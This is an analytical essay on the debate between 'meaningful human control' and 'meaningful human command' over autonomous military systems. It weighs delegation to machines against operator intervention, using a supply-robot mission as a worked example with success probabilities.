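Many governments and researchers want people to keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four conditions that most versions share. Operators must have enough training and information to make sound decisions. They must also have a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The system must be predictable and well tested, and someone must be accountable for it from design to disposal.

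Hepworth and colleagues want to replace this idea with "meaningful human command". The commander would set a machine's purpose and limits, and the machine would choose its actions within those limits. They argue that an enemy can defeat control by attacking the link it depends on, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy valuable. They also find it odd to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them until they are barely autonomous. In their view, delegation would not leave a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment.

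Devitt proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2023, based on the instructions patients can leave for their treatment in case they later become unable to speak. A commander could similarly set out in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. A list of fallbacks for each leg of a route is a modest example.

The ten-leg mission supports part of this argument, because a rule that an operator must steer at all times would cut the success rate to 27 percent. But few supporters of human control demand constant steering, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that control does not have to mean teleoperation. The mixed approach, in which the operator takes over at the ford when the link allows, meets the intervention condition on most missions and delegates the rest.

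The strongest objection to delegation is that a machine may not understand its orders well enough. A human driver ordered to deliver water by dusk would know what to do on finding wounded civilians along the way, even if the orders didn't mention them. Webb and Hunt doubt that robots can resolve such conflicts. When a robot has to choose between continuing its task and helping a civilian, they want it to pass the decision to a person.

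A table in *Meaningful Human Command* itself gives the critics some support. It lists 14 principles of mission command, highlights the six that Western armies name most often, and draws on a 2020 assessment of whether those six could apply to machines. The answer is yes for risk acceptance, no for mutual trust, and "Yes and No" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Those last four are the principles a machine would need most when something unexpected happened. Hepworth and colleagues reply that carefully designed interfaces might overcome some of the problems with shared understanding.

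Even the case for leaving risk acceptance to machines is weaker than it looks. It rests on their ability to calculate risks and act on them, but those calculations can be wrong if the data is out of date. For example, a robot with an old map could produce a precise but incorrect estimate of the risk of crossing a ford.

The case for requiring a person's decision depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do and whether anyone has time to correct it. It is much stronger for most weapons than for a supply robot, but weaker for defense against incoming missiles. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows for such differences but doesn't define the limits.

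For a supply robot, the two views lead to different orders mainly when the link is down at a hard leg of the route. Someone who favors control would have the robot wait on the near bank until the operator could steer it across, with a 95 percent chance of success. Someone who favors delegation would let it cross at once, with an 85 percent chance. Waiting is better if the chance of losing the robot during the wait is below about 10 percent. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance per minute of hitting a stationary robot, the robot can wait about five minutes.
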